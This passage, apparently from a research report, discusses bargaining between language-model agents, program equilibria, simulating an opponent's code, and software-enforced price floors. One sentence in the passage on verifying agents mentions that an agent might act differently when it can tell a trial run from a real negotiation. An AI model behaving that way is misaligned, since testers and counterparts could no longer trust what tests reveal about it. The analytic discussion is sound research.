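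The researchers ran each market only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. The agents had no memory of earlier markets. With memory, a buyer that lost several trades by bidding 40 might learn to bid 50, and the damage from full disclosure might then shrink. The researchers also didn't vary the agents' payoff preferences, so we can't tell from this experiment whether language models would treat a fair-minded counterpart differently if they could recognise one.

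### Agents that can read each other's policies

An agent's preferences and records mainly help a counterpart predict what the agent will do. If agents could read each other's policies, they would hardly need this information. In 2004 Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player would want to replace their own.

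Two players each submit a program to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If only one does, the other player gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once.

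An extra space in one of the programs would ruin this. Oesterheld later proposed a more tolerant program. With a small probability, say one tenth, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same, much as tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another. Each has a one in ten chance of stopping, so the chain is about ten steps long on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies it, so both players cooperate. A program that always defects earns only 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 on average against Oesterheld's program.

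Letting agents read each other's code makes agreements possible but doesn't determine which one they will reach. In the $10 game, a responder whose code refuses anything below $9 will get $9 from a proposer that reads the code and adapts. A proposer whose code never offers more than $1 will keep $9 if the responder adapts. If neither adapts, both get nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues' renegotiating programs address this problem, but they too have to read each other's code.

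Neural networks make this much harder. A language-model agent's policy depends on its weights, its prompt, its tools, any notes it keeps and the random choices it makes when it writes. The other side would need to see all of these, and would need some assurance that they describe the agent actually doing the negotiating. The prompt usually contains the reservation price, so a seller that disclosed its whole policy would reveal that price too. The two-message games suggest how much the seller could lose by doing so.

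Even with full access to an agent, the other side would still not learn much. No one can look at billions of weights and prove that the agent will refuse any offer below $3.33. Two copies of a model could compare their weights and confirm that they match, but their prompts would differ. Running a copy of the counterpart is more practical, but estimating how often the copy accepts a given offer would take many runs. An agent might also behave differently if it can tell a trial run from a real negotiation.

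Companies might have more success with a commitment enforced by software outside the model. Liu and colleagues' software blocked any offer below the seller's cost, whatever the model wrote. A similar short program could reject every bid below a published minimum, and a counterpart would only have to check that program and whether the agent could get around it. The seller could still keep its reservation price secret, because the published minimum need not equal it. But each company would want to publish a demanding minimum before the other did, and if both did so, they would again be playing the demand game.
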